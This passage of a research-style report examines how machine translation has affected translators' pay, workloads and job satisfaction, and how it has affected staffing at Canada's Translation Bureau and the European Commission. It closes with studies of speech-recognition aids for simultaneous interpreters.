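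Some clients return to human translators. CIOL, the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists, quotes a member who had to turn down work one January after a year of dwindling orders, and who hoped that clients were noticing the pitfalls of AI. Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators directly whether clients were returning and received mixed answers, with many unsure. Clients may not say that they are leaving for machine translation, or that they tried it before coming back.

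### Europe's freelancers since 2024

The European Language Industry Survey asks similar questions every year, which makes it more useful for tracking changes. In 2024, freelancers reported an overall fall in both activity and prices for the first time. In 2025, fewer than half considered freelance translation a viable long-term career, and 23% were considering giving up freelancing, according to Girletti and Lefer. Among those with less than two years' experience, confidence in the career fell from 69% to 41% in one year.

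ELIS Research warns that the answers reflect the general mood of the market as well as reality. They also come disproportionately from a few countries. In 2025, 40% of the freelancers were from France, Italy and Hungary, while seven were from Belgium. Even so, respondents distinguished their own situation from the market's, expecting their own activity to decline but not yet predicting a downturn for the whole industry. Some 57% said they earned enough from freelancing.

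Another European survey from 2024 had more positive results. Girletti and Lefer report that about 70% of the 600 respondents to the European Language Council's questionnaire said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and only 35.5% had less work. Differences in how respondents were recruited may explain part of the disagreement. Translators may also have meant different things by a price cut, since someone whose translation rate hasn't changed can still earn less per word if an agency sends more post-editing.

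Bowker and Rodrigues write that the 2026 industry survey included more reports of falling volumes, but also showed growth in entertainment, arts and culture. The survey's analysts are concerned about the workforce's high average age, because many people may soon retire with few young people to replace them.

### Rates per word and per hour

Girletti and Lefer collected the most detailed figures on pay. They surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium between June and August 2024, and 194 in Switzerland between October 2024 and January 2025. They recruited through the national translators' associations and their own social media accounts, and about a third of the respondents didn't belong to any association. The table gives average rates, with the number of respondents in brackets.

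| Who pays | Service | Per source word | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies, Belgium | Translation | €0.10 (90) | €35 (5) |
| Agencies, Belgium | Post-editing | €0.06 (40) | €33 (7) |
| Agencies, Belgium | Revision | €0.03 (31) | €38 (38) |
| Direct clients, Belgium | Translation | €0.12 (98) | €60 (19) |
| Direct clients, Belgium | Revision | €0.03 (15) | €48 (38) |
| Swiss agencies | Post-editing | Too few consistent answers | €53 (6) |
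| Swiss agencies | Revision | Not a main method | €60 (23) |
| Direct clients, Switzerland | Post-editing | Too few answers | €99 (25) |
| Direct clients, Switzerland | Revision | Not a main method | €94 (76) |

So Belgian agencies pay about 40% less per word for post-editing than for translation, which would cancel the average speed gain that Terribile found. This discount isn't simply due to a different mix of languages. In Girletti and Lefer's separate report on Belgium, *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), agencies paid an average of 9 cents a word for translation from English into French and 5 cents for post-editing. From Dutch into French, they paid 10 cents and 6 cents.

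These rates exclude the discounts for matches with stored translations. Belgian freelancers said agencies applied such discounts in 72% of cases for translation and 81% for post-editing. Some agencies expected them to post-edit certain segments without pay.

Agencies in Belgium seem to pay almost as much per hour for post-editing as for translation, but only twelve people supplied these figures. A post-editor paid 6 cents a word must finish 550 words an hour to earn €33, while a translator paid 10 cents a word needs to finish only 330. Whether the lower rate is fair therefore depends on how good the machine's draft is, and Belgian translators complained that agencies sometimes send poor drafts without warning them or raising the rate.

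Most translators would prefer to be paid by the hour for post-editing. In Belgium, 59 of the 81 people who answered considered this the best method, as did 76 of 94 in Switzerland. But Belgian freelancers reported an hourly rate in only 9 of 79 post-editing arrangements with agencies. The difference between the two countries is largely due to bargaining power. Swiss translators do most of their post-editing for direct clients, who pay them about the same per hour as for revising a human translation. Girletti and Lefer think this may show that these clients value the translator's expertise whether a person or a machine produced the draft. They caution that clients may still have different expectations for the two tasks, because earlier research by Girletti found that post-editing takes longer than revision.

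Rates for ordinary translation have fallen less than translators' complaints suggest. Belgian agencies paid around 10 cents a word in 2018, according to a survey by the national association, and about the same in 2024. Direct clients paid 13 cents in 2018 and 12 in 2024. Inflation has made both rates worth less, but pay falls more when a job changes from translation to post-editing. Belgian freelancers who offer post-editing said it made up 27% of their workload on average. If it also makes up 27% of the words they handle for agencies, their average agency pay per word is about 11% lower than for translation alone, even though neither the translation rate nor the post-editing rate has changed.

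### What translators earn

Half of the Belgian freelancers were dissatisfied with their income and 38% were satisfied, while in Switzerland 27% were dissatisfied and 60% were satisfied. The Swiss respondents were older, relied less on agencies and live in a country with a higher standard of living, so the gap doesn't show that machine translation has done less harm there. Among the Belgians, two thirds of those translating for direct clients were satisfied with what they earned from them, compared with a third of those translating for agencies and 21% of those post-editing for agencies.

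Post-editing may not fully explain that last figure. Translators who can't find better-paid work are probably more likely to accept post-editing, and they might be dissatisfied with their income anyway. But the respondents also gave specific reasons, including rates they couldn't negotiate and drafts that needed extensive rewriting.

British translators earn less than one would expect for such a highly educated group. In the survey by Penet and colleagues, their median profit was £28,125 a year, adjusted to a full-time week of 37.5 hours. At the time, the median salary was £29,500 for people without a degree and £45,000 for people with a postgraduate qualification, which 70% of the translators had. Profit and salary aren't quite comparable, because freelancers pay for their own holidays and pensions. The adjustment may also overstate the earnings of translators who work short weeks because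 they can't find enough work. Most respondents (87%) thought they would earn more in another job requiring a similar level of education.

In the 2024 survey of ITI members, only a quarter felt their pay was fair for their experience. Members with more direct clients reported fairer pay, more control and greater job satisfaction. Respondents also felt better paid when agencies gave them steady work and transparent terms.

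Translators, particularly literary translators, were poorly paid before AI, though AI can worsen their conditions. Publishers Weekly reports that an older declaration described translators as "grotesquely underpaid", and that a 2023 update found the industry still undervalued translation. PEN America's interviews with 17 translators and 20 editors for *Fairness in Publishing*, conducted between January 2025 and February 2026, suggest that little has changed since.

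### Work that people still like

Among the Quebec translators, 44% had mixed feelings about AI in their profession, over a quarter were positive, just over a fifth were negative and only 4% were neutral. Bowker and Rodrigues offered "mixed feelings" and "neutral" as separate answers because seeing both benefits and harm is different from not caring. Most respondents also said that the tools had affected their work, so they had experience on which to base their answers.

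Many translators enjoy their work despite being unhappy with their pay. In Belgium 64% were satisfied with their job overall, as were 73% in Switzerland. They most often mentioned how fulfilling translation is, followed by the freedom of working for themselves. In the British survey, 69% found their work fulfilling and 53% were satisfied with their working conditions, although 72% said conditions had worsened.

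Penet and colleagues looked for the reasons in the written comments. They sorted these by seven aspects of job quality that Eurofound, an EU agency, uses to compare occupations, and labelled each comment positive, neutral or negative.

| Aspect of the job | Comments | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospects | 451 | 10% | 70% |
| Earnings | 419 | 7% | 80% |
| Working time | 272 | 74% | 26% |
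| Use of skills and control over the work | 174 | 45% | 49% |
| Social environment | 91 | 25% | 69% |
| Work intensity | 65 | 5% | 89% |
| Physical environment | 38 | 18% | 82% |

Working time was the only aspect that drew mostly positive comments, mainly because freelancers can decide when to work and take holidays. Penet and colleagues conclude that the profile most resembles Eurofound's "poor quality" profile, and they worry that translators' love of the work hides how precarious it has become.

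The comments probably make the job look worse than it is. People who are content often have little to add to a questionnaire, and the same respondents were more positive on the tick-box questions. The researchers also chose the seven aspects after the survey, so some received far more comments than others because of the questions asked. Still, the negative comments on earnings agree with the income figures. Translators can find the work fulfilling and still be unable to live from it. One respondent described "very positive feelings about the work itself" alongside negative ones about the profession's future.

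The surveys differ on pressure at work. British translators wrote about tighter deadlines, and one compared the job to being a "word mill" that could never match a machine's output. Girletti and Lefer didn't find time pressure to be a major complaint in Belgium and Switzerland, where several respondents mentioned having less work. Both findings could be true of the same market if agencies demand faster delivery but send fewer jobs.

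### Refusing to post-edit

Before language models were widely available, many translators could still refuse to post-edit. In the summer of 2022, the French translators' society SFT sent a questionnaire to about 1,600 contacts, according to TermCoord, the European Parliament's terminology service. SFT's *Rapport enquête statistiques métiers de la traduction* (2022) says the survey was also open to non-members. Bowker and Rodrigues report that 57% of the respondents refused post-editing because it was uninteresting or badly paid. Those who accepted it got about a fifth of their business from it.

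Two years later, about half of the freelancers in the Belgian and Swiss surveys offered post-editing. Among the Belgians who didn't, some said they had enough translation work or no requests for post-editing, while others found it boring, thought it harmed the profession or weren't sure how to price it. Bowker and Rodrigues report that post-editing averaged 23.5% of translators' work in the UK survey by Sakamoto and colleagues. For nearly two thirds of those translators it was less than a quarter of their work, but for almost a fifth it was more than half. By late 2025, more of the Quebec translators agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing.

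Sakamoto and colleagues found that translators who did more post-editing felt less fairly paid, thought the job suited them less well and were less engaged with the companies that gave them work. Post-editing may not be the cause, because agencies may send more of it to translators with little bargaining power. ITI also reports that wellbeing was lower among post-editors who faced unclear rates, lacked control and were excluded from decisions about how to run projects. Translators might therefore object less to the same software if they had more say in how to use it. Belgian freelancers similarly complained about agencies that make them use expensive translation software or awkward online platforms.

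Experienced translators in the ITI survey were less engaged with post-editing than others. They may dislike it more, have enough other clients to avoid it, or earn less from it. In Merali's experiment, stronger language models saved fast translators much less time than slow ones. If experienced translators tend to be fast, a uniform discount costs them more than it costs beginners.

### Has the work become less skilled?

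De-skilling can mean that a job comes to require less skill, or that people lose skills they no longer use. The surveys contain some evidence of the first. Several British respondents said technology prevented them from using their skills fully, and all 18 comments about how this might change in future were negative. In most of these comments, respondents feared that post-editing would take over and leave less room for creativity. Belgian translators likewise described post-editing as dull or uncreative.

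But post-editing can be difficult even when it is boring. A post-editor who checks a fluent contract for a missing "not" needs much of the knowledge required to translate it. The low rate doesn't prove that the work requires little skill, since Swiss direct clients pay as much per hour for post-editing as for revision.

Some translators say their texts have become harder. Cuennet, who translates from German into French in Switzerland, told Ara Balears (*Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession*) that clients now machine-translate the easy texts and send him the difficult ones. His workload has decreased. Another interviewee, Oliver, says that simple and repetitive commissions have stopped coming in, while complex or sensitive ones are piling up. This fits Autor and Thompson's account of jobs that lose their easy tasks, but it is hardly typical. A specialist with government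 clients is more likely to keep the difficult texts than a generalist who depends on agencies.

In Quebec, "generalist" was the most common answer when translators listed their fields, whereas about three quarters of the Belgian and Swiss respondents specialised in at least one field. Bowker and Rodrigues see being a generalist as a risk because AI handles general texts increasingly well. The Quebec translators apparently saw the risk too, since their most common strategies for staying in work were specialising and taking further training. Many had also started to offer additional services.

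Translators may therefore be doing more skilled work on some jobs and less skilled work on others. These surveys can't show whether post-editing makes translators worse at translating, because they didn't test anyone's ability. A proper test would follow the same translators for several years and have them translate comparable texts from scratch at the start and the end.

### Staying or leaving

Bowker and Rodrigues asked whether translators were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Of the 197 who answered, 52.8% said no, 29.4% said yes and 17.8% were undecided. In the ITI survey a year earlier, 66% intended to stay for at least five years. In the French survey of 2022, 9% were considering changing careers, and another 15% planned to make translation a smaller part of their work.

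The survey questions were too different to establish that the desire to leave has risen steadily, although the percentages give that impression. The European survey asked about ending a freelance career, which could include taking a salaried job as a translator. The Quebec question mentioned AI, which may have prompted some respondents to think of it as a reason to leave and led others, who wanted to retire or earn more, to answer no. People who think of leaving may also stay, and none of these surveys followed its respondents to see who left.

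Thirty of the ITI members who wrote comments were considering leaving the profession, mostly because they had too little work or their rates were too low. Sakamoto and colleagues also found that translators based in the UK and those translating into English were less motivated to stay. In the survey by Penet and colleagues, 48% of respondents were unlikely to recommend translation as a career and 26.5% were likely to. One respondent said they would have recommended it wholeheartedly five years earlier but no longer would.

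### Fewer supervisors for trainees

Besides entry-level work, beginners need experienced translators who are willing to teach them. In Quebec, 48 respondents said they were in a position to supervise student placements. AI had made 13 of them unwilling to do so, 10 less willing and 7 more willing, while the other 18 were as willing as before.

The numbers are small, but students who can't find a supervisor may not qualify for certification, because Quebec's association recognises a degree as a route to certification only if it includes a work placement. The 2025 and 2026 European surveys also showed signs that companies were becoming reluctant to take interns. The survey analysts thought the general downturn might be responsible and did not yet have enough data to call this a trend.

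A translator with too little work may have none to share with a student, and a company that can get a usable draft from a machine has less immediate reason to train someone. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest making more use of government subsidies, such as a Canadian programme for young people that pays up to half the cost of a temporary job in a company or public body, and up to 70% in a non-profit. They also suggest that universities run simulated translation agencies, in which students manage projects, translate, revise and post-edit. These simulations take a lot of teaching time, which may be hard to find in small programmes with falling enrolment.

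## What large employers, publishers and agencies have done

Freelancers who lose a client can usually only guess why, but large public employers publish how many people they employ, how much they translate and sometimes why they are cutting posts. This makes it easier to judge how many of those posts would have been cut even without machine translation.

### A quarter fewer staff in Ottawa

Canada's Translation Bureau, the federal service that translates for Parliament and government departments, plans to shrink by 339 employees between 2025 and 2030 by not replacing people who retire or resign. According to CAPE, the translators' union, that is nearly a quarter of the workforce (*Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts*, 2025). The business plan cites the Bureau's financial viability and "an overall drop" in demand, as departments turn to free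 internet tools or buy their own AI systems, according to The Canadian Press (*Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*, 2026). The 339 include managers and administrators, and the government says the number could change with demand.

The first-year figures come from the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025* and *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. Fiscal years end on 31 March.

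| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,269 | 1,172 | −8% |
| Translators | 730 | 683 | −6% |
| Words translated by professionals | 325 million | 253 million | −22% |
| Of these, for departments and agencies | 263 million | 210 million | −20% |
| Hours of interpreting for departments | 22,200 | 19,000 | −14% |

The Bureau lost 97 employees in a year, well above the 68 that an even pace would require. Only 47 of the employees lost were translators. Administrative and corporate staff shrank by 12%, a faster rate than for translators.

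The volume of work has fallen much faster than the number of staff. The Government of Canada's *The Translation Bureau* gives a total of 371 million words for 2023–24, and professionals translated 32% less than that in 2025–26. The Bureau had forecast a smaller fall of 9.4% in 2024–25 and a further 2.4% in 2025–26, according to The Canadian Press' *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau*, from March 2025. The published totals fell by 12% and 22% in those years.

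Freelancers, who are not included in the headcount, probably absorbed much of the difference. Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president in the union, told Reevely and Hemmadi (2025, *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*) that the Bureau was outsourcing less. He said its own translators had more work even as orders fell, and that managers were using AI tools to push them to work faster.

### Where the machine's words came from

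In June 2025 the Bureau launched its own translation tool, now called GCtranslate, partly because public servants were pasting sensitive text into free websites. By the end of June 2026 the tool had translated about 380 million words, about 50% more than the professionals translated in the last fiscal year.

Most of those words can't have been taken from professional translators, whose total fell by only 72 million. The direction of translation also suggests this. About 30% of GCtranslate's output, or 114 million words, went from French into English, compared with only about 7% of the professionals' departmental work, or some 15 million words a year. Public servants are apparently translating a lot of text that they would otherwise have read in French, left untranslated or run through a free website.

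The best evidence that technology also reduced the Bureau's orders is an internal presentation that Reevely and Hemmadi obtained. According to the presentation, demand from departments fell 17% in 2023–24, although they were producing more text. The business plan gives a 7.8% fall for the same year, so the two documents must measure demand differently. The Justice Department's own tool, JUSTranslate, handled more than 57 million words in its first year, including tests, and the department acknowledged that some of this work would otherwise have gone to the Bureau.

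But the plan also cites spending restraint, an election and two increases in the Bureau's own rates as causes. The Bureau charges departments for translation and depends largely on those fees. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Translation Bureau Revolving Fund* (2025) shows losses of $4.3 million in 2023–24 and $0.4 million the following year. Raising prices just as a free alternative was spreading may have driven away some clients.

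Interpreting offers a rough comparison, because departments had no official AI tool to replace it. If budgets and the election reduced both services equally, they would account for 14 points of the 20% fall in departmental translation, and machine translation for at most the other six. That assumption is shaky, since a department can cancel a meeting more easily than it can drop a French text that the law requires. Still, the Bureau would probably have lost some posts without machine translation, though fewer than it now plans to cut.

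### More pages, fewer people in Brussels

CEPA's *Will AI Topple the European Tower of Babel* reports that the European Commission's translation service cut its permanent translators from 2,450 to around 2,000, while its yearly volume rose from 2 million pages in 2013 to 2.5 million in 2022. The staff figures probably cover the whole service, including managers and assistants. POLITICO (2023) put the reduction at 17% over a decade and linked it to the growing use of machine translation. The Commission replaced its older engine with a neural one, eTranslation, in 2017.

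Pages per employee rose by about half, on CEPA's figures. Part of the reduction in staff came from a general reform in 2014 that cut the workforce of all EU institutions by 5%, according to EUbusiness. For a service of 2,450 people, that means about 120 of the 450 posts lost. The institutions made up for the cut by lengthening the working week from 37.5 to 40 hours, according to a Commission paper that Eder and Sheftalovich describe in *No further staff cuts please*. The longer week adds less than 7% to what each person can do, so it explains only a small part of the rise in pages per employee. Better software could explain much of the rest, but so could outsourcing, because the page counts include work by contractors.

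Outsourcing explains the most recent growth. The 2024 figures come from the European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025), the 2025 figures from its *Key figures for 2025* (2026), and the outsourced share from its page on how the service works.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 1,944 | 1,895 |
| Pages translated | 2.34 million | 2.50 million |
| Share outsourced | 30% | 36% |
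| Pages translated in-house, per employee | 844 | 844 |
| Pages outsourced | 703,000 | 900,000 |

The last two rows follow from the others. Staff produced as many pages each in 2025 as in 2024, so the first two rows alone are not evidence that AI made them more productive. The Commission met the extra demand by sending 28% more pages to contractors. Those contractors may well have used machine translation for the extra pages, and may earn less per page than they once did, but the Commission bought more outside translation that year, while Ottawa bought less.

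The European Commission's machine translation system, eTranslation, delivered 19 million pages in 2017, 197 million in 2023 and 890 million in 2025. The 2025 total was about 356 pages for every page from the Commission's translation service. eTranslation's users include public administrations, universities and small businesses across Europe, and nobody would have paid translators for most of those pages. The Commission's translators may use or ignore the output.

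EU law protects part of the work of EU translators. A 1958 regulation requires the institutions to draft laws in all the official languages, and every version has the same legal force. Law-making accounts for 57% of the pages they translate. The regulation keeps up demand for translation but doesn't require a person to do it. Web pages and other public communication have less protection. Their share of the pages fell from 19% to 15% in 2025, a drop of about 70,000 pages. Some of this text may have moved to raw machine translation, which the Commission offers for websites, but a change in political priorities could also explain the drop.

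### Cuts with other causes

In 2026, management at the Council of the EU announced that it would remove 46 support posts from the translation units, two for each of 23 languages, and keep 12 of them in a mobile team. Union Syndicale, a staff union, protested in *LING Restructuring* (2026) that management had justified the cuts with document-formatting software that wasn't yet working. Because the posts belong to assistants and the software doesn't translate, we can learn little about machine translation from this case.

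The United Nations is an even weaker example of software replacing translators. UN News (2025) reported that the revised budget proposal for 2026 would cut resources by 15.1% and posts by 18.8% across the organisation. Any translators who lose their posts under that budget would lose them because the organisation is short of money, whether or not it then uses software to do their work.

Staff numbers can also fall because people leave. At the Translation Centre in Luxembourg, which works for EU agencies, one translator told Paperjam that a team of eight or nine had shrunk to three or four. Many of the remaining staff also wanted to leave and blamed the management. But turnover at the centre was only 5.3% in 2024, about half the 2023 rate, so such losses must have built up over several years or fallen on a few teams.

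Belgium's highest court for civil and criminal cases has reduced translation because it has too few people to do it. The Brussels Times' *Court suspends the full translation of all its judgments* reports that, as a temporary response to a chronic backlog, the court now translates only summaries and keywords between Dutch and French unless a chamber asks for more. Machine drafts might let the court translate more without anyone losing a job, provided it could find people to check them.

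### Agencies sell something else

Traditional agencies' revenue shrank in 2025, and the largest have responded by expanding into other businesses. TransPerfect, an American group, earned less than half of its revenue from language services that year, according to Slator's *TransPerfect 2025 Financial Results*. The group bought companies in film production, visual effects, dubbing and outsourced business services, along with Unbabel, a translation technology company. Phil Shawe, its co-chief executive, conceded that some people might see the drop below half as a sign of trouble for the language industry, but called it "a true paradigm shift" towards packages of language services, technology and consulting.

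TransPerfect's revenue grew 7%, according to the headline of the Chinese version of Slator's article. The company made so many acquisitions that this figure is a poor measure of how much translation it sold. Buying a visual effects studio lowers the share of revenue from translation even if translators have as much work as before.

Chinese agencies send clients raw machine output for nearly 30% of tasks, according to the Chinese industry report that Peng Tianyang presented in June 2026. The client still pays the agency for these tasks, but no translator gets a share. The percentage counts tasks rather than words or money, so if these are mostly short, cheap jobs, translators have lost less than 30% of the income.

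Fan adds that 99.1% of professional translators in China now work with machines in some way, so some of the tasks that companies neither automate fully nor send for post-editing must also involve machines. Clients still want people as well. About 52.4% of those surveyed needed AI translation, 60% written translation and 73% in-person interpreting. The categories overlap, and the same company may want machine translation for its emails and a human translator for its contracts.

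AI probably contributed to the fall in the Chinese translation industry's output in 2025. Fewer orders from exporters or a price war between agencies could also have reduced output, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Other agencies are moving in the opposite direction from TransPerfect, at least in their advertising. Apertera (2026), a Toronto company that sells both AI and professional translation, announced in October an "even greater emphasis" on specialist translators for legal, financial and regulated clients. A company that only wanted to charge more for the same service might issue a similar press release. A rise in the number of specialists Apertera hires or the rates it pays them would be more convincing evidence.

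### Romances and other commercial fiction

Peng also told the Beijing audience that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. But publishers have begun to print fiction that people have edited from a machine draft. Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest publisher in the Netherlands, said in November 2024 that it would test AI translation into English on fewer than ten commercial novels, with the authors' permission and a single round of editing. It chose books whose English rights it hadn't sold and didn't expect to sell. These novels would most likely not have been translated into English otherwise, so the experiment took no commissions from translators and created a little work for an editor.

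Harlequin's case in France is different because its romances already had translators. In December 2025, French translators' associations said that the publisher was dropping its translators in favour of Fluent Planet, a company that has people revise machine output. HarperCollins France, which owns the imprint, confirmed that it was running tests with the company. It cited falling sales and the need to keep the books cheap, and said that experienced translators were still involved. Falling sales might have led it to publish fewer romances or pay less for them anyway. But cheaper machine translation gives a struggling publisher a reason to cut translation costs first, and here it does seem to have replaced some of the paid work.

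Both publishers chose genre fiction, where books are numerous, cheap and soon outdated. That was a cautious choice in 2024. By 2026, readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study could hardly tell unedited machine versions of literary novels from published translations, so publishers may not limit machine translation to genre fiction for long.

### When clients come back

The presentation that Reevely and Hemmadi obtained includes photographs of mistranslated signs. On one, at what looks like a security checkpoint, the bin for keys and phones is called a "poubelle" (rubbish bin) in French. A road sign tells cyclists to ride "un seul fichier" (a single computer file or folder) instead of in single file. The government began extending GCtranslate to the whole public service in April 2026. In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported that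 the tool had made many errors in its first six months.

In May 2025, Hersberger claimed that clients who switch to AI "usually run back to human translators after a few months", once they find serious mistakes or omissions. Some surely do, but in the fiscal year that had just begun, the Bureau's professionals translated 22% fewer words. If clients were returning, many more must have been leaving, or those who returned were sending much less work.

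Errors in the government tool's output can also create work for translators, because public servants can ask them to review it, which adds to the Bureau's workload. According to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), the tool handles routine content and translators keep the more complex texts. The rollout is due to continue until March 2027. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, the secretariat will monitor whether departments adopt the tool and reassess the requirement within two years, so the policy could still change.

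Rules that require human involvement protect translators more reliably than the risk of machine errors does, because clients can choose to accept that risk. In Canada, official legal publications still go through human translators, although the Justice Department has its own AI tool for slides and court submissions. In the United States, a 2024 federal health regulation required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of a critical text. A hospital can therefore comply by paying a translator to review machine output, which may pay less than translating the text from scratch.

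Certified translation, in which a named person or company vouches for the translation of a document such as a birth certificate or court record, seems to be in a stronger position. In *AI Takes the Easy Translation Jobs*, Gray (2026) cites data from the translation company Protranslate showing that such jobs have held up where a human has to be accountable. Protranslate has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells certified translations, but the claim is plausible because clients are partly buying a signature. It usually makes no difference to the office receiving the document whether the signatory translated it or corrected a machine translation.

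Kelly Burke, Canada's official languages commissioner, has said that a qualified professional needs to be involved when the government uses AI to translate. This advice doesn't prevent the cuts. The union has a stronger argument in the Official Languages Act, which gives French and English equal status. More than 90% of federal translation is into French, so poor machine output mostly harms French speakers, and the government can't treat translation quality as a matter of convenience.

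### The closure in Monterey

In 2025, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, announced that it would end its on-site graduate programmes in the summer of 2027. Its translation and interpreting school is among the best known in the world. Fan writes that many in the profession saw AI as the main cause of the closure.

Middlebury College, which owns the institute, attributed the closures to falling enrolment and the institute's financial losses. The institute is also closing its on-site programmes in subjects such as nuclear non-proliferation and environmental policy, which better translation software can't explain. Fear of AI may have worsened the deficit by discouraging some people from paying for a translation degree. But if the institute had been otherwise healthy, the college would normally have closed only the translation department.

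The change in Ottawa is smaller and easier to link to demand for translators. The Translation Bureau had 69 student translators in 2024–25 and 36 a year later. Over the same period, its scholarships for interpreting students rose from 19 to 52. Budget cuts alone would probably have reduced both, so the Bureau apparently expects to need new interpreters more than new translators.

### Past translations as training data

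The Canadian and European tools learned from the work of the translators whose jobs they are changing. Translation engines are trained on pairs of matching sentences in two languages, which large translation services produce every day. GCtranslate was trained on 8 billion words that the government had accumulated over decades, according to Slator's *Government of Canada Launches GCtranslate*. The Bureau's translators also assess its output, and the government plans to retrain it periodically on texts that professionals have selected.

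When EU translators finish a document, the system uploads it to Euramis, a shared archive that serves as their translation memory and as training material for eTranslation, the EU's machine translation engine. Their routine work therefore improves the engine. According to DGT (2026), the European Commission's translation department, the archive holds 2 billion sentences and grows by 400,000 a day.

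Translators' bodies such as the Society of Authors want developers to get consent before training on a translation and to pay for its use. They also want disclosure of which works are in the training data and of when products sold to the public use machine translation. Translators' legal position varies. Employers generally own what their staff write at work, so the governments in Ottawa and Brussels did not need permission to train on their staff translators' work. Many freelancers sign their rights over to an agency. Literary translators often keep the copyright in their translations, which is separate from the author's copyright in the original, so they have the strongest claim.

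Veen Bosch & Keuning asked its novelists whether it could translate their books by machine, but their consent would not cover the translators whose earlier work was used to train the machine in Dutch and English. Peng listed the open questions in China, which include how far developers may use copyrighted translations, whether a translation made jointly by AI and a person has copyright, and who must get the original author's permission.

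One argument for paying translators is that the engines needed their translations. The argument against is that translators were already paid for that work, and that people have always learned from one another's published work without a fee. A translator might reply that the original fee wasn't set with training engines in mind, and that a person who learns from published translations doesn't go on to translate 380 million words in a year.

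Even a generous payment scheme would replace little of a translator's income. A translator who wrote 400,000 words a year for 25 years, all of which went into Canada's 8-billion-word collection, would have supplied 10 million words, or one part in 800. If the government shared out $1 million a year in proportion to the words supplied, that translator would receive $1,250 a year. Consent could matter more than payment, since translators who can refuse can also bargain over rates and credit. But this would work only if enough of them refused together, because a developer that already has billions of sentences would lose little if one translator refused.

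## Interpreting: software that helps interpreters and systems that replace them

Canada's Translation Bureau is funding more interpreting students while taking on fewer student translators, so it apparently expects software to affect interpreting less than translation. Exposure scores and most employment figures can't test this because they combine the two jobs, even though the work differs. A translator can reread a sentence, look up a term and have a colleague revise the result, whereas listeners hear an interpreter's first attempt.

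In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses while the interpreter renders the passage, usually from notes. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks at the same time as the speaker, usually a few seconds behind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that simultaneous interpreters may work in pairs or small teams because long sessions are tiring.

### Why numbers and names cause trouble

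The best-known explanation of the strain is the effort model of Daniel Gile, an interpreting researcher. Yuan and Wang (2023), in *Cognitive processing of the extra visual layer of live captioning*, give it as a sum:

SI = L + M + P + C

Simultaneous interpreting combines listening and understanding, holding what was said in short-term memory, producing speech in the other language, and coordinating these three tasks. All four draw on the same limited mental capacity, and when their combined demands exceed it, the interpreter leaves something out or gets it wrong. Gile's "tightrope hypothesis" is that interpreters normally work so close to this limit that a small extra demand can cause a failure.

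Suppose a speaker says that a fund lent €43,750 to a firm called Kowalczyk and Sons in Bydgoszcz while the interpreter is still finishing the previous sentence. Context helps with ordinary words, and a forgotten one usually has a synonym, but nothing in the sentence helps the interpreter reconstruct 43,750. The interpreter may cut the previous sentence short to say the number before forgetting it, or wait and have to hold five digits in mind while the next sentence begins. A mistake may therefore appear in an easy sentence nearby. *The Effort Models* (Gile, 2026) lists long numbers and composite names among the "problem triggers", along with words that have no ready equivalent in the other language.

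The best evidence that simultaneous interpreters work close to the limit of their mental capacity is that their errors are so irregular. In *Testing the effort models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, Gile (1999) had ten professionals interpret the same speech. They made mistakes in different places, and many of the mistakes were each made by only a few of the ten. When they interpreted the speech again, some got passages wrong that they had got right the first time. If the passages had been too difficult, the errors should have been more consistent.

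Van Paridon, Roelofs and Meyer (2019) object that it isn't clear how anyone could test the model, and Gile now calls it a teaching device. Yuan and Wang also cite a 2018 experiment in which numbers took extra effort but interpreters rendered the words around them no worse. Still, the model is a good way to think about software in the booth. Displaying a number on a screen reduces the load on the interpreter's memory, but Gile counts reading it as an additional effort that competes with the others.

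### Help on the screen

Computer-assisted interpreting (CAI) originally meant glossaries that interpreters prepared before an event. Newer tools use speech recognition to show numbers, names and terms, or a full transcript, while the speaker is talking.

The gains in accuracy on numbers are large. *Multimodal input in computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting* (Peng, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that students' accuracy on numbers rose from 56.5% to 86.5% when Desmet and colleagues simulated such a tool in 2018. In *Automatic speech recognition in the booth* (2021), Defrancq and Fantinuoli tested a real tool that recognised numbers with 96% precision. Their six students looked at it for just over half of the numbers and improved on almost every type of number. A pilot study, *Enhancing numerical accuracy*, found that software helped students with numbers as much as a human colleague in the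 booth did.

But the students in the 2021 test also came to depend on the tool. Peng and colleagues report that they rendered 94.9% of numbers completely with its help and 50% when it temporarily failed. The rate was 69.1% in booths that never had it. These percentages are rough because there were so few students, but interpreters can apparently do worse with a tool that fails without warning than with no tool.

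Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, found that interpreters could cope with a three-second delay in the display without much loss of accuracy or fluency.

Captions show everything the speaker says, so they give interpreters more help and more to read. Yuan and Wang had 13 trainees interpret half of a speech on Zoom with live captions and half without. In passages full of numbers and names, the error rate was 23.2% with captions and 53.6% without. When a number appeared, the trainees looked almost entirely at the captions. Each condition used a different set of four passages. The researchers matched them for readability and speed, but differences in the material could still explain part of the gap.

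Peng and colleagues measured overall quality as well as numbers. They asked 30 Chinese students to interpret four English speeches under different conditions, and got usable results from 29. Four raters scored quality out of 24, and the students rated their own mental load on a shortened NASA-TLX questionnaire.

| What the student received | Quality | Rated load |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 13.5 | 24.2 |
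| Sound and video of the speaker | 14.0 | 23.2 |
| Sound and transcript | 16.8 | 19.5 |
| Sound, video and transcript | 17.5 | 19.9 |

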